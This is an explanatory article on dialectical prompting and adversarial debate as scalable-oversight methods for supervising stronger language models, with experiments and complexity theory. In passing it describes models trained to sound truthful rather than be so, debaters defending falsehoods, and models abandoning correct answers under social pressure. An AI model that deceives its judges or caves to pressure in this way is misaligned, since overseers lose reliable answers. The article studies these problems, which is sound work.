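# Dialectical prompting and adversarial debate as ways to get truthful answers from AI

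## The problem of the weak judge and two ways to use opposing arguments

People who ask a large language model a question often cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one. Dialectical prompting and adversarial debate are two families of methods that address this problem with opposing arguments, which might expose the flaw in a wrong answer. In dialectical prompting, a model writes a case for an answer (the thesis), then a case against it (the antithesis), and then merges the two into one answer (the synthesis). In adversarial debate, two models argue for opposing answers in a zero-sum game before a judge, who may be a person or another model. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) formalized this game.

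Suppose a model has written a program that sorts lists of numbers, and someone who cannot read code but can put three numbers in order by hand wants to know whether it works on every list. The program takes the first number, puts everything smaller before it and everything larger after it, and repeats the procedure on each part. Numbers equal to the first one belong to neither group, so the program drops them. It therefore works only on lists with no repeated numbers. Given [3, 3, 1], it returns [1, 3] instead of [1, 3, 3], so the correct answer to the person's question is no.

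### Truthful and honest

A model is truthful when what it states is true, and honest when it states what it believes. The distinction comes from *Truthful AI* (2021), a paper by Owain Evans and colleagues on standards for AI systems that make claims to people. A model can be honest without being truthful, or the reverse. If it tests the sorting program only on lists of different numbers, concludes that the program works and reports this, it is honest but its report is false. A debater assigned to argue that the program fails may do so while believing that the program works, in which case it is dishonest but its claim is true.

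A rule that enforced honesty alone would not be enough, because an honest model with false beliefs passes them on. Evans and colleagues also describe the AI counterpart of a lie as a falsehood that is "actively selected for", with no mention of intent. If training rewards persuasive answers, and some false answers are more persuasive than true ones, training will favor those falsehoods regardless of what the model believes.

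When two models in an adversarial debate defend opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them is defending a falsehood, perhaps knowingly. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) openly accept that debate pressures the model on the wrong side to make the most compelling case it can. Only the judge's final verdict has to be truthful, and the speeches are a means of reaching it.

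### When checking the answer stops working

Irving and colleagues describe tasks at increasing levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, people can do the task themselves and show a model how. At the next, they cannot do it but can recognize success, as with a robot doing a backflip. At harder levels, the answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a person to notice until somebody points it out. That objection may also contain a flaw that somebody else has to point out, and so on.

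The sorting program is on that third rung for a person who cannot read code, and random testing would probably miss its bug. If this person tries a thousand random lists, each of ten numbers between one and a million, each list has about a 45 in a million chance of containing a repeat. The whole batch therefore has only about a 4 percent chance of exposing the bug. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, state that a passed check is evidence only if the check had a known chance of exposing an error, however the model responds. In their example, an organizer who checks one of a conference schedule's J requirements at random has at least a 1 in J chance of catching a faulty schedule. Someone who doesn't know about the bug can't calculate a comparable figure for random sorting tests.

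A weak judge is one who does a task less well than the models being judged, and the problem of supervising models from that position is called scalable oversight. The definitions in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) show that the term's meaning has shifted. In 2016 it meant making good use of the limited time people have to supervise training. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues used it to mean supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires, a problem that more human time does not solve. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites mathematical proofs, software engineering and medical diagnosis as areas where people can no longer simply check a model's output.

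Ordinary training methods depend on such checks. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards outputs that get high ratings. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) warn in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, this method teaches models to sound truthful without necessarily being so.

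Bowman and colleagues tested whether people can get correct answers from an unreliable model by questioning it. They used a design called sandwiching, in which the model is better at the task than the participants but worse than experts, and the experts (here, an answer key) only mark the results at the end. Participants chatted with the model about specialized exam questions and about stories too long to read in the five minutes allowed. They beat the model's own accuracy by about 10 percentage points and their unaided accuracy by up to 36. But Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalyzed the data and found that on the exam questions, participants who went beyond one turn of conversation were less likely to answer correctly. This pattern fits a simpler strategy than cross-examination, in which people answer the questions they know and otherwise believe the model,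 and which helps only as long as they know things the model does not.

In another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people received long answers from GPT-4 and could research its claims online. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. Researching the claims made them more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. GPT-4 is an old model, but this bias would probably be no less of a problem with a better one, whose mistakes would be rarer and subtler.

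Quantitative modeling suggests that oversight will get harder as the capability gap widens. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels (2025) modeled chains of supervision in which trusted models oversee stronger ones, which then become the trusted overseers of the next generation. With a gap of 400 Elo points (in chess, a gap at which the stronger player scores about ten points out of eleven), the estimated success rate was 51.7 percent for debate and under 14 percent for each of three other oversight games. All four rates were lower against stronger systems. The methods remain research proposals, and *Comprehension Audits* reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such protocols in production.

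### Roles and rewards

The judge reads the arguments and gives the verdict. A debater defends one answer against an opponent who defends another. A critic assesses an answer that someone else proposed and doesn't have to supply a rival one. Critics differ in how much freedom they have. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the critic's reward depends on getting the answer rejected. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the critic decides for itself whether to agree.

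The usual baseline for debate is consultancy, in which a consultant argues for an answer with no opponent. It comes in two versions. Michael and colleagues assigned the consultant the right or the wrong answer with equal probability, so a judge who always believed the consultant would be right half the time. In open consultancy, one of the arrangements compared in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), the consultant chooses which answer to defend. This version is closer to what happens when someone asks a chatbot a question and then quizzes it about the reply. It is also harder for debate to beat, because a capable model will usually choose the correct answer. A finding that debate outperforms consultancy therefore means little without knowing which version the experimenters used.

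Rewards matter at least as much as roles. Participants can earn a reward for winning, for agreeing or for informing the judge.

Kenton and colleagues give a clear example of rewarding models for winning. A weaker model acts as the judge and votes eight times on whether a proposed solution is correct. The model that wrote the solution receives the fraction of votes that accept it, and the critic receives the fraction that reject it, so six accepting votes give the writer 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Because the two rewards always add up to one, the incentives are the same as in a zero-sum game.

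One of the training schemes in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2025) rewards agreement. Three copies of a model exchange answers, and an answer earns 1 if it matches the majority's final answer and 0 if it does not, regardless of which answer is correct.

Kenton and colleagues also trained a critic that was rewarded for bringing the judge to the true verdict, which means supporting correct solutions and refuting incorrect ones. This is the right incentive, but giving this reward requires knowing the true verdict, and anyone who knows it has little need for a debate. A supervisor who doesn't know the answer can still count votes and agreement. These are proxies for the truth, and much of the argument about these methods concerns how good each proxy is. Irving and colleagues base debate on the claim that it is harder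 to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, the debater who is right should tend to win.

Judges can have incentives too. Michael and colleagues scored their human judges by the formula log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. Before the deduction for rounds, a judge who gives the correct answer 50 percent scores −1 and one who gives it 90 percent scores about −0.15. Asking for another round lowers the score by 0.05, so it is worthwhile if it is likely to resolve much of the judge's uncertainty. Because the score is logarithmic, judges also do best on average by reporting the probability they actually believe. The experimenters could score judges this way only because they already knew the correct answers.

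| Method | Who argues | Who decides | What earns a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialectical prompting | One model, for and against in turn | The same model, in its synthesis | Usually nothing; the model follows a prompt |
| Adversarial debate | Two models on opposing sides | The judge | Winning the judge's verdict |
| Consultancy | One model, unopposed | The judge | Persuading the judge |
| Multi-agent discussion | Several models, which revise their answers | The group, by consensus or majority vote | Often nothing; in some training schemes, agreement |

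Jiang and colleagues tell two models to look for the correct answer together and let either one change its mind. An instruction is weaker than a reward, and their stated assumption is that the models generally follow instructions. That assumption is disputed. After Bowman's (2023) talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, an audience member asked why AI systems should not work more like peer review, where people argue for what they believe. Bowman replied that this works among people because we usually trust that they mean what they argue, but that with language models we are closer to a criminal trial, where everyone's motives are somewhat suspect.

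### Two practices called "debate"

The practice in the last row of the table often causes confusion because many papers call it "multi-agent debate". That usage comes largely from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023). In the paper's method, several copies of a model answer a question separately, read one another's answers and then revise their own, usually until they agree. In one example, the copies were asked to count the gems in a treasure chest. One copy first answered 225 and another answered 595. After reading the second copy's reasoning, the first changed its answer to 560 and then to 595, which was correct. There was no judge, and the copies faced no penalty for changing their answers.

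In Irving and colleagues' game, a debater that abandons its line of argument concedes and loses. "Debate" therefore refers both to a procedure that relies on participants changing their minds and to one that penalizes them for it. This ambiguity persists. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) defines multi-agent debate as a consensus-seeking process, and Samanta and colleagues cite Du's and Irving's methods together as frameworks that use consensus, although Irving's does not. Elasky and colleagues distinguish the two procedures. "Multi-agent discussion" is the better name for the cooperative one, and it leaves "debate" for contests before a judge.

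### The sorting program under each method

In a consultancy, suppose the consultant defends the program. It explains that the program puts smaller numbers before the first entry and larger ones after it, and that repeating this must put everything in order. Each step sounds right, but the consultant never mentions numbers equal to the first entry, and a judge who cannot read code has little reason to ask about them.

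In a debate, the opponent answers the same speech with [3, 3, 1]. The judge sorts the three numbers by hand, runs the program, sees that a 3 is missing from the output and rules against the program without having read any code. Elasky and colleagues saw critics help judges in this way on programming problems, by supplying an input on which the proposed code fails. The example favors debate because the refutation is short and the judge can check it. If the program had been correct, no single list could have proved it, and the judge would have had only the opponent's failure to find a bad one as evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on the opponent's skill and effort in looking, which is one reason to reward opponents for winning.

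A multi-agent discussion might start with two copies of a model answering yes and a third answering no, citing [3, 3, 1] as a counterexample. If the first two check the list, they switch to no and the group is right. If the third switches to yes because it is outnumbered, the group agrees on a wrong answer, and a reward for matching the majority would reinforce that switch.

With dialectical prompting, the thesis is that the program works, the antithesis is that it fails on [3, 3, 1], and the outcome depends on how the model combines the two. A good synthesis is that the program fails when entries repeat and works on all other lists. This keeps what was right in the thesis but still answers no, because a compromise between a correct and an incorrect answer to a yes-or-no question is not correct. A worse synthesis is that the program is mostly correct. That is true of random ten-entry lists,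 since the program sorts more than 99.99 percent of them, but it doesn't answer whether the program works on *every* list. Someone who took it for a qualified yes and ran the program on a payroll would lose an entry as soon as two employees earned the same.

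## Thesis, antithesis and synthesis as a procedure

Dialectical prompting can run for several rounds. In each round, the model lists statements that support the thesis and statements that support its negation, then looks for a synthesis that the whole list supports better than either the thesis or its negation. The synthesis becomes the thesis of the next round, until the model reaches a set limit. During training, a person could grade how well the statements support each answer, in the hope that the model eventually learns to judge this itself.

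### Reaching a third answer

The main argument for this procedure over debate is that it can end with an answer nobody proposed at the start. Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the choice of a vacation, in which Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. If Bob's case for Bali makes Alice realize that she should have proposed Hawaii, she can't admit it without losing. She therefore keeps defending Alaska, and the judge has to choose between Alaska and Bali even though Alice knows of a better place. A single model working through thesis, antithesis and synthesis can switch to Hawaii without losing.

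Defenders of debate have two replies. First, debaters choose their own answers before the debate begins, and may even choose the same one, so a debater that can foresee the case for Bali will propose Hawaii from the start. Second, the result of a debate can be used to train the model. If Alaska keeps losing to warmer places, the model becomes less likely to propose Alaska, and Hawaii appears in later debates. Both replies have some merit, but the improvement they describe happens before or after a debate. The objection still holds within a single debate, and it is strongest when an experimenter has assigned the sides.

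Merging a thesis and antithesis into a synthesis does not guarantee progress. A dialectic may fail to settle because each new synthesis is no better supported than the last, much as a debate may fail to settle when each new statement flips the judge's opinion. The procedure also relies on one model to attack its own answer seriously, with no opponent rewarded for attacking it.

People who use the procedure usually credit it to Hegel, which is only loosely right. In *Thought Flow Nets*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2021) attribute the triad's popularity to Heinrich Moritz Chalybäus and warn against simply equating it with Hegel's method. In Hegel's version, a view breaks down because of its own one-sidedness, whereas a model that has to produce an antithesis can take its objection from anywhere.

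### One round of the loop

Abdali, Solodko and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed version of the procedure in *Self-reflecting Large Language Models*. Most of them work at Microsoft, and one is a philosopher who writes on Hegel. A model that has become confident in an answer tends to repeat it when told to think again. To fix this known weakness of self-criticism, they require an objection before any revision.

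Each round begins with a current view. The model imagines being someone who has noticed a defect in that view, and writes an opposing view that corrects it. For generating ideas, Abdali and colleagues list four kinds of defect to look for:

- The view has elements that it does not fully define.
- It leaves out relevant cases.
- It conflicts with cases that it is supposed to cover.
- It makes sense only in relation to some other view.

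The model then writes a third view that unifies the two with respect to that defect and explains where they agree and differ. For math problems, the instructions are more concrete. The model lists what two opposing solutions have in common and the defects of each, then works out a third solution that ends in a single answer.

In symbols, if T(i) is the view at the start of round i, A is the step that produces the opposition and S is the step that unifies, then

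T(i+1) = S(T(i), A(T(i))).

The opposition depends only on the current view, while the synthesis depends on both and becomes the starting point of the next round.

One of their examples starts with the thesis that energy is continuous. The antithesis is that electrons in atoms have discrete energy levels, so energy sometimes comes in packets. The synthesis is that energy behaves as continuous in classical settings and as quantized in quantum ones. The procedure works best in cases like this, where the thesis and antithesis are each right about part of the subject and the synthesis specifies which part.

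The temperature sets how random the model's choice of words is, so a higher temperature gives more varied text. Abdali and colleagues kept it constant for the opposition, usually at 0.5. For the synthesis they tried both a constant temperature and one that falls from round to round according to τ(i) = τ₀e^(−θi). The falling temperature is meant to let the model explore early and refine later. In the energy example, with τ₀ = 0.7 and θ = 0.3, it fell from 0.70 in the first round to 0.21 in the fifth.

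The other setting is when to stop. In the experiments on generating ideas, a panel of models voted on each synthesis, and the loop ended unless a majority found it valid and a majority found it novel. "Valid" meant that the synthesis followed the instructions for unifying the two views, and "novel" meant that it added something to the previous view. The panel did not vote on whether the synthesis was true, and Abdali and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting ideas may be scientifically wrong. On the reasoning benchmarks, they dropped the vote and ran up to three rounds.

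A self-correcting system has to stop at the right moment. In an earlier system by Schuff and colleagues, a small network estimated how correct an answer was and then adjusted the answer to raise that estimate. Larger adjustments improved the answers at first and then made them worse. The system gained up to 9.6 points on a standard measure of answer quality, but only when the experimenters used the correct answers to stop each run at its best point.

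### What happens to the opposition

Abdali and colleagues observed that the most novel syntheses came early. In later rounds, meaningful objections became harder for the model to produce, and it sometimes repeated old ones. They take this as a sign that the view has become comprehensive and stable.

Their own examples suggest a less flattering explanation. After the first round on energy, most of the objections are requests for clearer definitions, more examples and more attention to the limits of quantum field theory. The final synthesis includes a concession that those limits need critical evaluation. Another run started from the Keynesian advice that a government should spend more and cut taxes in a recession and do the reverse in a boom. The panel stopped the loop after four rounds because it found nothing novel. By then the synthesis was that intervention can stabilize the economy but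 must be balanced against long-term effects, efficiency, crowding-out, governance and global factors. This is hard to object to partly because, unlike the original claim, it doesn't recommend any specific policy that could turn out to be wrong.

A view can become harder to attack by getting better or by getting vaguer, so a model's difficulty in finding objections doesn't show that the view has improved. The model may also have missed objections that exist.

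### Three constraints, none of them truth

The formal part of the paper treats each view as a theory, meaning a set of statements, and gives the synthesis three properties:

- *Consistency*: the synthesis does not contradict itself.
- *Preservation*: it keeps every statement that the thesis and the antithesis share.
- *Progress*: it contains something that is not in the thesis and something that is not in the antithesis.

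Abdali and colleagues call these properties provable, but they are constraints the unifying step is supposed to meet, and a language model, unlike a logical operator, is not guaranteed to meet them. The prompts include instructions along these lines. When the loop generates ideas, the panel's vote on validity is a rough check that the model followed them, but the reasoning benchmarks had no such check.

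Even a model that followed the procedure perfectly could end up with a false answer. Suppose the thesis about the sorting program that drops repeated numbers is that it sorts every list correctly and is fit for general use. The antithesis is that it sorts every list correctly but is unfit for use, because it is very slow on long lists that are already in order. (The slowness is real, since each pass through such a list sets aside only one number.) The synthesis is that the program sorts every list correctly and is fit for use except on long lists that are already in order. This is consistent, and it goes beyond the thesis by including the slowness and beyond the antithesis by allowing general use. But it also keeps the common ground, the false claim that the program sorts every list correctly. The requirement to preserve common ground makes the model keep the errors its two positions share,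 and there are probably quite a few when the same model wrote both.

The paper also claims that the common ground between thesis and antithesis can never shrink from one round to the next. This does not follow from the three constraints, because the next antithesis can attack anything in the synthesis, including points on which the previous thesis and antithesis agreed.

### Results against ordinary self-criticism

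Abdali and colleagues compared their loop with several ways of prompting a model once, and with self-refine, in which a model critiques and revises its own answer. Self-refine is the more informative comparison because, like the loop, it lets the model work on an answer more than once. Three of the four benchmarks contain math word problems. GSM8K is the original set, GSM-Symbolic varies the details of the problems, and GSM-hard uses more awkward numbers. The fourth, MMLU Pro, has difficult multiple-choice questions from many subjects.

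The dialectical loop helped the GPT models most on GSM-Symbolic. GPT-4o scored 88.4 percent with the loop and 85.2 percent with self-refine, while GPT-4o-mini scored 77.0 and 70.9 percent. Both models made about a fifth fewer errors with the loop than with self-refine. On MMLU Pro, GPT-4o scored 74.9 percent with either method, and on GSM-hard it did slightly worse with the loop.

The paper's main results use whichever of the two temperature schedules did better on each benchmark. This gives the loop two attempts at each benchmark, while self-refine gets one. The table shows the percentage of correct answers under both schedules for some of the comparisons.

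| Model and benchmark | Self-refine | Loop, constant temperature | Loop, falling temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GSM-Symbolic | 85.2 | 87.9 | 88.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini, GSM-Symbolic | 70.9 | 77.0 | 76.9 |
| GPT-4o, MMLU Pro | 74.9 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| GPT-4o, GSM-hard | 65.5 | 64.6 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM-hard | 58.5 | 65.8 | 64.5 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B, GSM8K | 89.8 | 90.7 | 89.5 |

The larger gains appear with either temperature schedule, but some of the smaller ones depend on which is used. On GSM8K, the dialectical loop with Qwen 2.5-7B beats self-refine at a constant temperature and loses to it at a falling one, so its reported win depends on picking the schedule after seeing the scores. These results suggest that structured opposition helped noticeably on some math problems and made little difference on many others. The models tested were also small or older, and the stronger models of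 late 2026 make fewer of the errors that the loop corrected.

### When the model must object

*Evaluating LLM Reasoning Beyond Correctness and CoT* (Abbasloo, 2026) reports a much less encouraging result. Abbasloo, who is also at Microsoft, built a test called SIEV that puts a model through thesis, antithesis and synthesis to see how well its reasoning stands up. A first copy of the model answers the question and explains its reasoning. A second copy criticizes the answer and proposes another. The first copy then reads the criticism, which it is told came from another agent, and updates its answer.

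Abbasloo ran 21 models on GSM8K and on MMLU, an easier predecessor of MMLU Pro. On both benchmarks, every model was less accurate after the synthesis than before. On GSM8K, OpenAI's o3 fell only from 97.1 to 93.6 percent, but GPT-5 fell from 96.8 to 82.0 percent and GPT-5-chat from 96.4 to 56.2 percent. Some models improved on a few MMLU topics, though.

The instructions explain part of this. Abbasloo told the second copy to challenge the answer even if the answer seemed correct, and said it did not need to provide the right one. Since the models' first answers on GSM8K were nearly always right, most of the objections were to correct solutions. The second copy was like a debater assigned the wrong side, except that the judge was a copy of the same model and had just been told to update its answer.

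Still, the models' losses varied widely under the same instructions. The second copy of o3 gave a different answer from the first on 95.5 percent of the GSM8K questions, and o3 lost 3.5 points. GPT-5-chat received opposing answers less often, on 85.2 percent of questions, but lost 40.2 points. Abbasloo concludes that high scores on ordinary tests can hide fragile reasoning. It is safer to conclude only that these models differ greatly in how well they can tell bad objections from good ones, and that accuracy on the first attempt doesn't reveal this. Models can also reject good objections. On one physics question, GPT-5 kept its wrong initial answer after receiving a correct objection.

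When another model wrote the antithesis, GPT-5's accuracy on GSM8K after synthesis rose by 5.4 to 14 points, depending on the model. Abbasloo suggests that a model's own objections resemble its thesis too closely in tone and structure to provide useful contrast. But even a gain of 14 points only brings GPT-5 to about 96 percent, slightly below its accuracy before any objections.

On GSM8K, GPT-4o finished at 95.5 percent in Abdali and colleagues' loop and at 84.2 percent in Abbasloo's. The experiments differ in other ways, but the wording of the prompts probably explains a large part of the gap. In Abdali and colleagues' loop, the model looks for defects in both solutions before it settles on an answer, while in Abbasloo's it receives a one-sided attack on its own solution.

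*Understanding the Effects of Iterative Prompting on Truthfulness* (Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions. Asking "Are you sure?" just once after each answer reduced accuracy from about 70 to about 45 percent. The model typically apologized and changed its answer. For example, it correctly said that Canada is independent of the United Kingdom, but when questioned, it said that Canada is part of it. Changes from right to wrong were more than twice as common as changes from wrong to right.

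Krishna and colleagues then removed the hint of doubt and just repeated the original question. This time accuracy rose over ten rounds, from 69.1 to 74.2 percent. GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, and current models may not apologize so readily. But the experiment separates two effects of an antithesis, which gives the model another chance to think and also suggests that it was wrong. The suggestion harmed accuracy even though the extra chance improved it, an early case of a model giving way to social pressure.

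### When the model may agree

In *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (Candussio, 2026), the antithesis does not have to disagree with the first answer. The work, a master's thesis from the University of Trieste, tests five small open models on multiple-choice questions that require combining facts from several passages, with the relevant passages supplied. The model first picks an option, then comments on whether that option is correct and why. Finally, it reads the question, the passages, its first choice and the comment, and decides on an answer, which may be an option that neither earlier step proposed.

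On 352 questions that ask for a comparison, such as which of two magazines started first, Phi-3-mini's accuracy rose from 53.4 to 80.7 percent and Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 48.3 to 87.2 percent. Each question had only two options, so both models started near the 50 percent expected from guessing. They did this poorly in the first step because the software forced them to output an option immediately, without writing any reasoning. The antithesis step was their first chance to reason in words.

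Candussio measured each step's effect on accuracy separately. In the basic version, averaged over three sets of questions, the antithesis raised accuracy by 19 to 35 points, depending on the model, and the synthesis added another 0.6 to 2.5 points. In a version with two worked examples of how to combine the earlier steps, the synthesis lowered accuracy by 2 to 3 points for three of the five models. Candussio calls this overthinking and recommends stopping at the antithesis on easy questions.

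A better baseline is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons through the question once and then answers. The pipeline did only slightly better than chain-of-thought on the two-option questions, and in one case did slightly worse. On WikiHop, a harder set with up to 60 options per question, the pipeline scored 1.9 to 15.6 points higher. These figures use the version of the pipeline that worked best for each model, and the pipeline also takes two more steps than chain-of-thought. A second look at a hard question seems to help, but there is little evidence that merging two positions does.

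### Why averaging two guesses can help

The case for merging is stronger when the answer is a number. The psychologists Herzog and Hertwig showed this with people in 2009, using a method called dialectical bootstrapping. *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd* (Gomilsek, Hoffrage and Marewski, 2024) describes the experiment. Participants estimated the years in which historical events happened. They then had to assume that their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether it was too high or too low, and make a second estimate based on this new perspective. On average, the midpoint of the two estimates was closer to the truth than the first estimate, and the improvement was larger than in a control group that simply guessed again.

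Averaging two guesses partly cancels their errors when one is too low and the other too high. Suppose the true number is 115 and someone guesses 100 and 140. The first guess is 15 too low and the second is 25 too high, but their average, 120, is only 5 too high. If the guesses are 130 and 140, both are too high, so the errors don't cancel. Their average, 135, is 20 too high, which is better than the second guess but worse than the first.

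When two guesses are averaged, the error of the average is never larger than the average of the two errors. It is smaller when the guesses fall on opposite sides of the truth, but even then the average improves on the first guess only if the second doesn't overshoot too far. If the first guess is off by *a* in one direction and the second by *b* in the other, the average is off by half the difference between *a* and *b*, which is smaller than *a* only if *b* is less than three times *a*. For example, if the first guess is 100 and the truth is 115, any second guess between 115 and 160 improves the estimate, while a guess of 170 makes it worse.

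The "assume you were wrong" instruction is meant to push the second guess to the other side of the truth, but how well it works is disputed. White and Antonakis reanalyzed Herzog and Hertwig's data using other measures of accuracy and reached different conclusions about its benefits. Gomilsek and colleagues ran a new test in which 285 people estimated facts about animals, such as how long a red fox lives. The two guesses fell on opposite sides of the truth in only about 7 to 20 percent of cases, depending on the group. Averaging the guesses beat the first guess in 70.6 percent of those cases, but in every group, it did so in only slightly more than half of all cases. On this overall measure, people told to assume they were wrong did not do better by a statistically significant margin than people who just guessed again.

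The independence of the guesses also seems to matter. According to *Measuring the crowd within again*, a replication study, Vul and Pashler found that averaging two guesses by the same person helped more when the guesses were made three weeks apart. Gomilsek and colleagues confirmed an earlier finding that asking a second person helps more than asking the same person twice. Similarly, GPT-5 did better when a different model wrote the antithesis, though the final answer there came from revision rather than averaging.

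### Why the gain does not carry over to yes-or-no questions

A yes-or-no question has no midpoint to move to, so a synthesis can at best pick whichever of the two answers is right.

Averaging two answers to a yes-or-no question cannot make their errors cancel, even if the answers are expressed as probabilities. Suppose the correct answer is yes, or 100 percent. A model first gives yes a probability of 90 percent and then, after considering the opposite, 30 percent. Both figures are too low, and their average of 60 percent is off by 40 points, midway between the original errors of 10 and 70. Because the truth is always at 0 or 100 percent, two guesses can never fall on opposite sides of it. Averaging may still help protect against overconfidence.

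What remains is a matter of keeping right answers and correcting wrong ones. Let *p* be the share of questions that the thesis gets right, *h* the share of those right answers that the model abandons in the synthesis, and *r* the share of wrong answers that it corrects. Accuracy after the synthesis is

p(1 − h) + (1 − p)r,

which is higher than *p* only if (1 − p)r is greater than ph.

This condition also holds for any other question with a single correct answer, and it accounts for much of the contrast between the experiments. The more accurate a model already is, the better it must distinguish valid objections from invalid ones to gain from considering them. Candussio's models started at about 50 percent on the two-option questions (*p* ≈ 0.5), so they needed only to correct wrong answers at a higher rate than they abandoned right ones. GPT-5-chat started at 96.4 percent in Abbasloo's test.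 To improve, it would have had to correct wrong answers at almost 27 times the rate at which it abandoned right ones. Even if it had corrected every error, abandoning 4 percent of its right answers would have lowered its accuracy.

If the antithesis has to oppose the thesis on a yes-or-no question, its verdict carries no information, because a thesis of yes will always produce an antithesis of no. Any improvement has to come from the reasons given, and the model has to be able to tell whether they are good. The list [3, 3, 1] is a good reason because it is a counterexample to the thesis that the program sorts every list. Once the model has checked it, it should abandon that thesis rather than try to merge it with the antithesis.

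## The zero-sum debate game and what has been proved about it

Adversarial debate rewards an opponent for attacking an answer well. In the game that Irving and colleagues defined, two debaters see the same question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A judge then picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Each debater tries to maximize its chance of winning, so neither gains by helping the other.

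The game is mainly a way to train models. After training, a developer can ask a model a question and use its first answer without running the debate, because a model that has learned to win debates should open with an answer it can defend.

### One path through the tree

In Irving and colleagues' vacation example, Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice then objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who knew nothing about passports might favor Bali after the opening answers, Alaska after the objection and Bali again after the reply. The debate therefore continues until one debater sees no way to change the judge's mind and resigns, even if the judge feels sure before then.

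The full case for either place is a tree in which every claim branches into objections and every objection into replies. A debate follows a single path through it. That can be enough because each debater picks the branch that is best for its own side, so if Alice's strongest objection to Bali fails, her weaker ones would have failed too. Similarly, a beginner watching two Go masters can't evaluate their moves, but can count the score at the end and conclude that the winner is probably the stronger player.

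All this depends on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting. If the assumption holds, they hope that both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every equilibrium, meaning every pair of strategies in which neither debater can do better by changing only their own.

### How a limited judge can decide very hard questions

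To see which problems the game could solve in principle, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, such a judge can solve the class of problems called P. If a single model can give it a solution to check, it can also handle the class NP, which includes puzzles like sudoku, where a completed grid is easy to check even when it is hard to find.

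A second debater extends the judge's reach further. Let q be the question, x a statement by Alice, y a reply by Bob and H the judge's program, which outputs 1 if Alice wins. In a debate of two statements, Alice can be sure of winning exactly when

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1.

Each further exchange adds another "there is a statement by Alice such that, for every reply by Bob" to the formula. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. By a standard theorem, every problem in PSPACE can be written as a formula of this kind, with a number of statements that is polynomial in the length of the question. If the correct answer is yes, the formula is true, so Alice has a winning reply to anything Bob may say. If the correct answer is no, the formula is false, and Bob has a winning reply to anything Alice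 may say. The debater defending the correct answer therefore always wins with optimal play.

The proof is short because the definition of the game nearly matches a definition of PSPACE. PSPACE is a very large class of problems, which includes working out who wins a turn-limited game of Go from the opening position and simulating a physical system for exponentially many steps.

### A million pieces and one check

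Irving and colleagues also describe a debate about counting prime numbers, which shows where the savings come from. Suppose the question is how many primes there are below 1,048,576. The correct answer is 82,025, but Alice says 82,026. The rules require her to give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to her total. The true counts are 43,390 and 38,635, so at least one of hers is wrong. Bob points to a half with a wrong count, Alice splits that half in the same way, and they repeat the process.

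After 20 splits, one of the original 1,048,576 numbers is left, and Alice has made a false claim about it, for example that 91 is prime. The judge finds that 91 is 7 times 13 and rules for Bob, having done 20 additions and tested one number. If Alice had given the true total and the true figure at every split, Bob would have had nothing false to point to, and she would have won whichever halves he chose. Doubling the range adds one split, so 40 splits are enough for about a trillion numbers.

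The theorem holds only if both debaters play optimally, which here requires Bob to know which half is wrong. A laptop can list all the primes in a range this small, but if the numbers were hundreds of digits long, no computer could count them and Bob would have to guess. Irving and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming the debaters have unlimited computing power, and they call their complexity results "analogies only". Training may also fail to reach optimal play, or may settle in an equilibrium in which the judge learns nothing from the debate.

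The judge must also decide the last step correctly, and being right on average is not enough. A judge who is wrong about one number in 1,000 is wrong about roughly 1,050 numbers in this range. Since Bob chooses the path, he can win if he is skilled enough to find one of these numbers and lead a truthful Alice to it.

### Why one model is not enough

In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that a polynomial-time judge can check any claim in PSPACE by asking a single untrusted prover randomly chosen questions, without a second debater. His method first rewrites the whole computation as algebra. The judge then tests the resulting formula at random numbers, such as 17, where the original computation used only 0 for no and 1 for yes. This works for a program whose code is known, but not if one of the steps is a person deciding whether a clause in a contract is misleading, because a person can only read real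 clauses, and no real clause corresponds to 17.

Complexity theorists model a step like this as an oracle, which answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect. A theorem relativizes if it remains true when everyone involved can consult the same oracle. Unlike Shamir's theorem, the debate theorem relativizes, because the judge only has to carry out the final check, not rewrite it as algebra.

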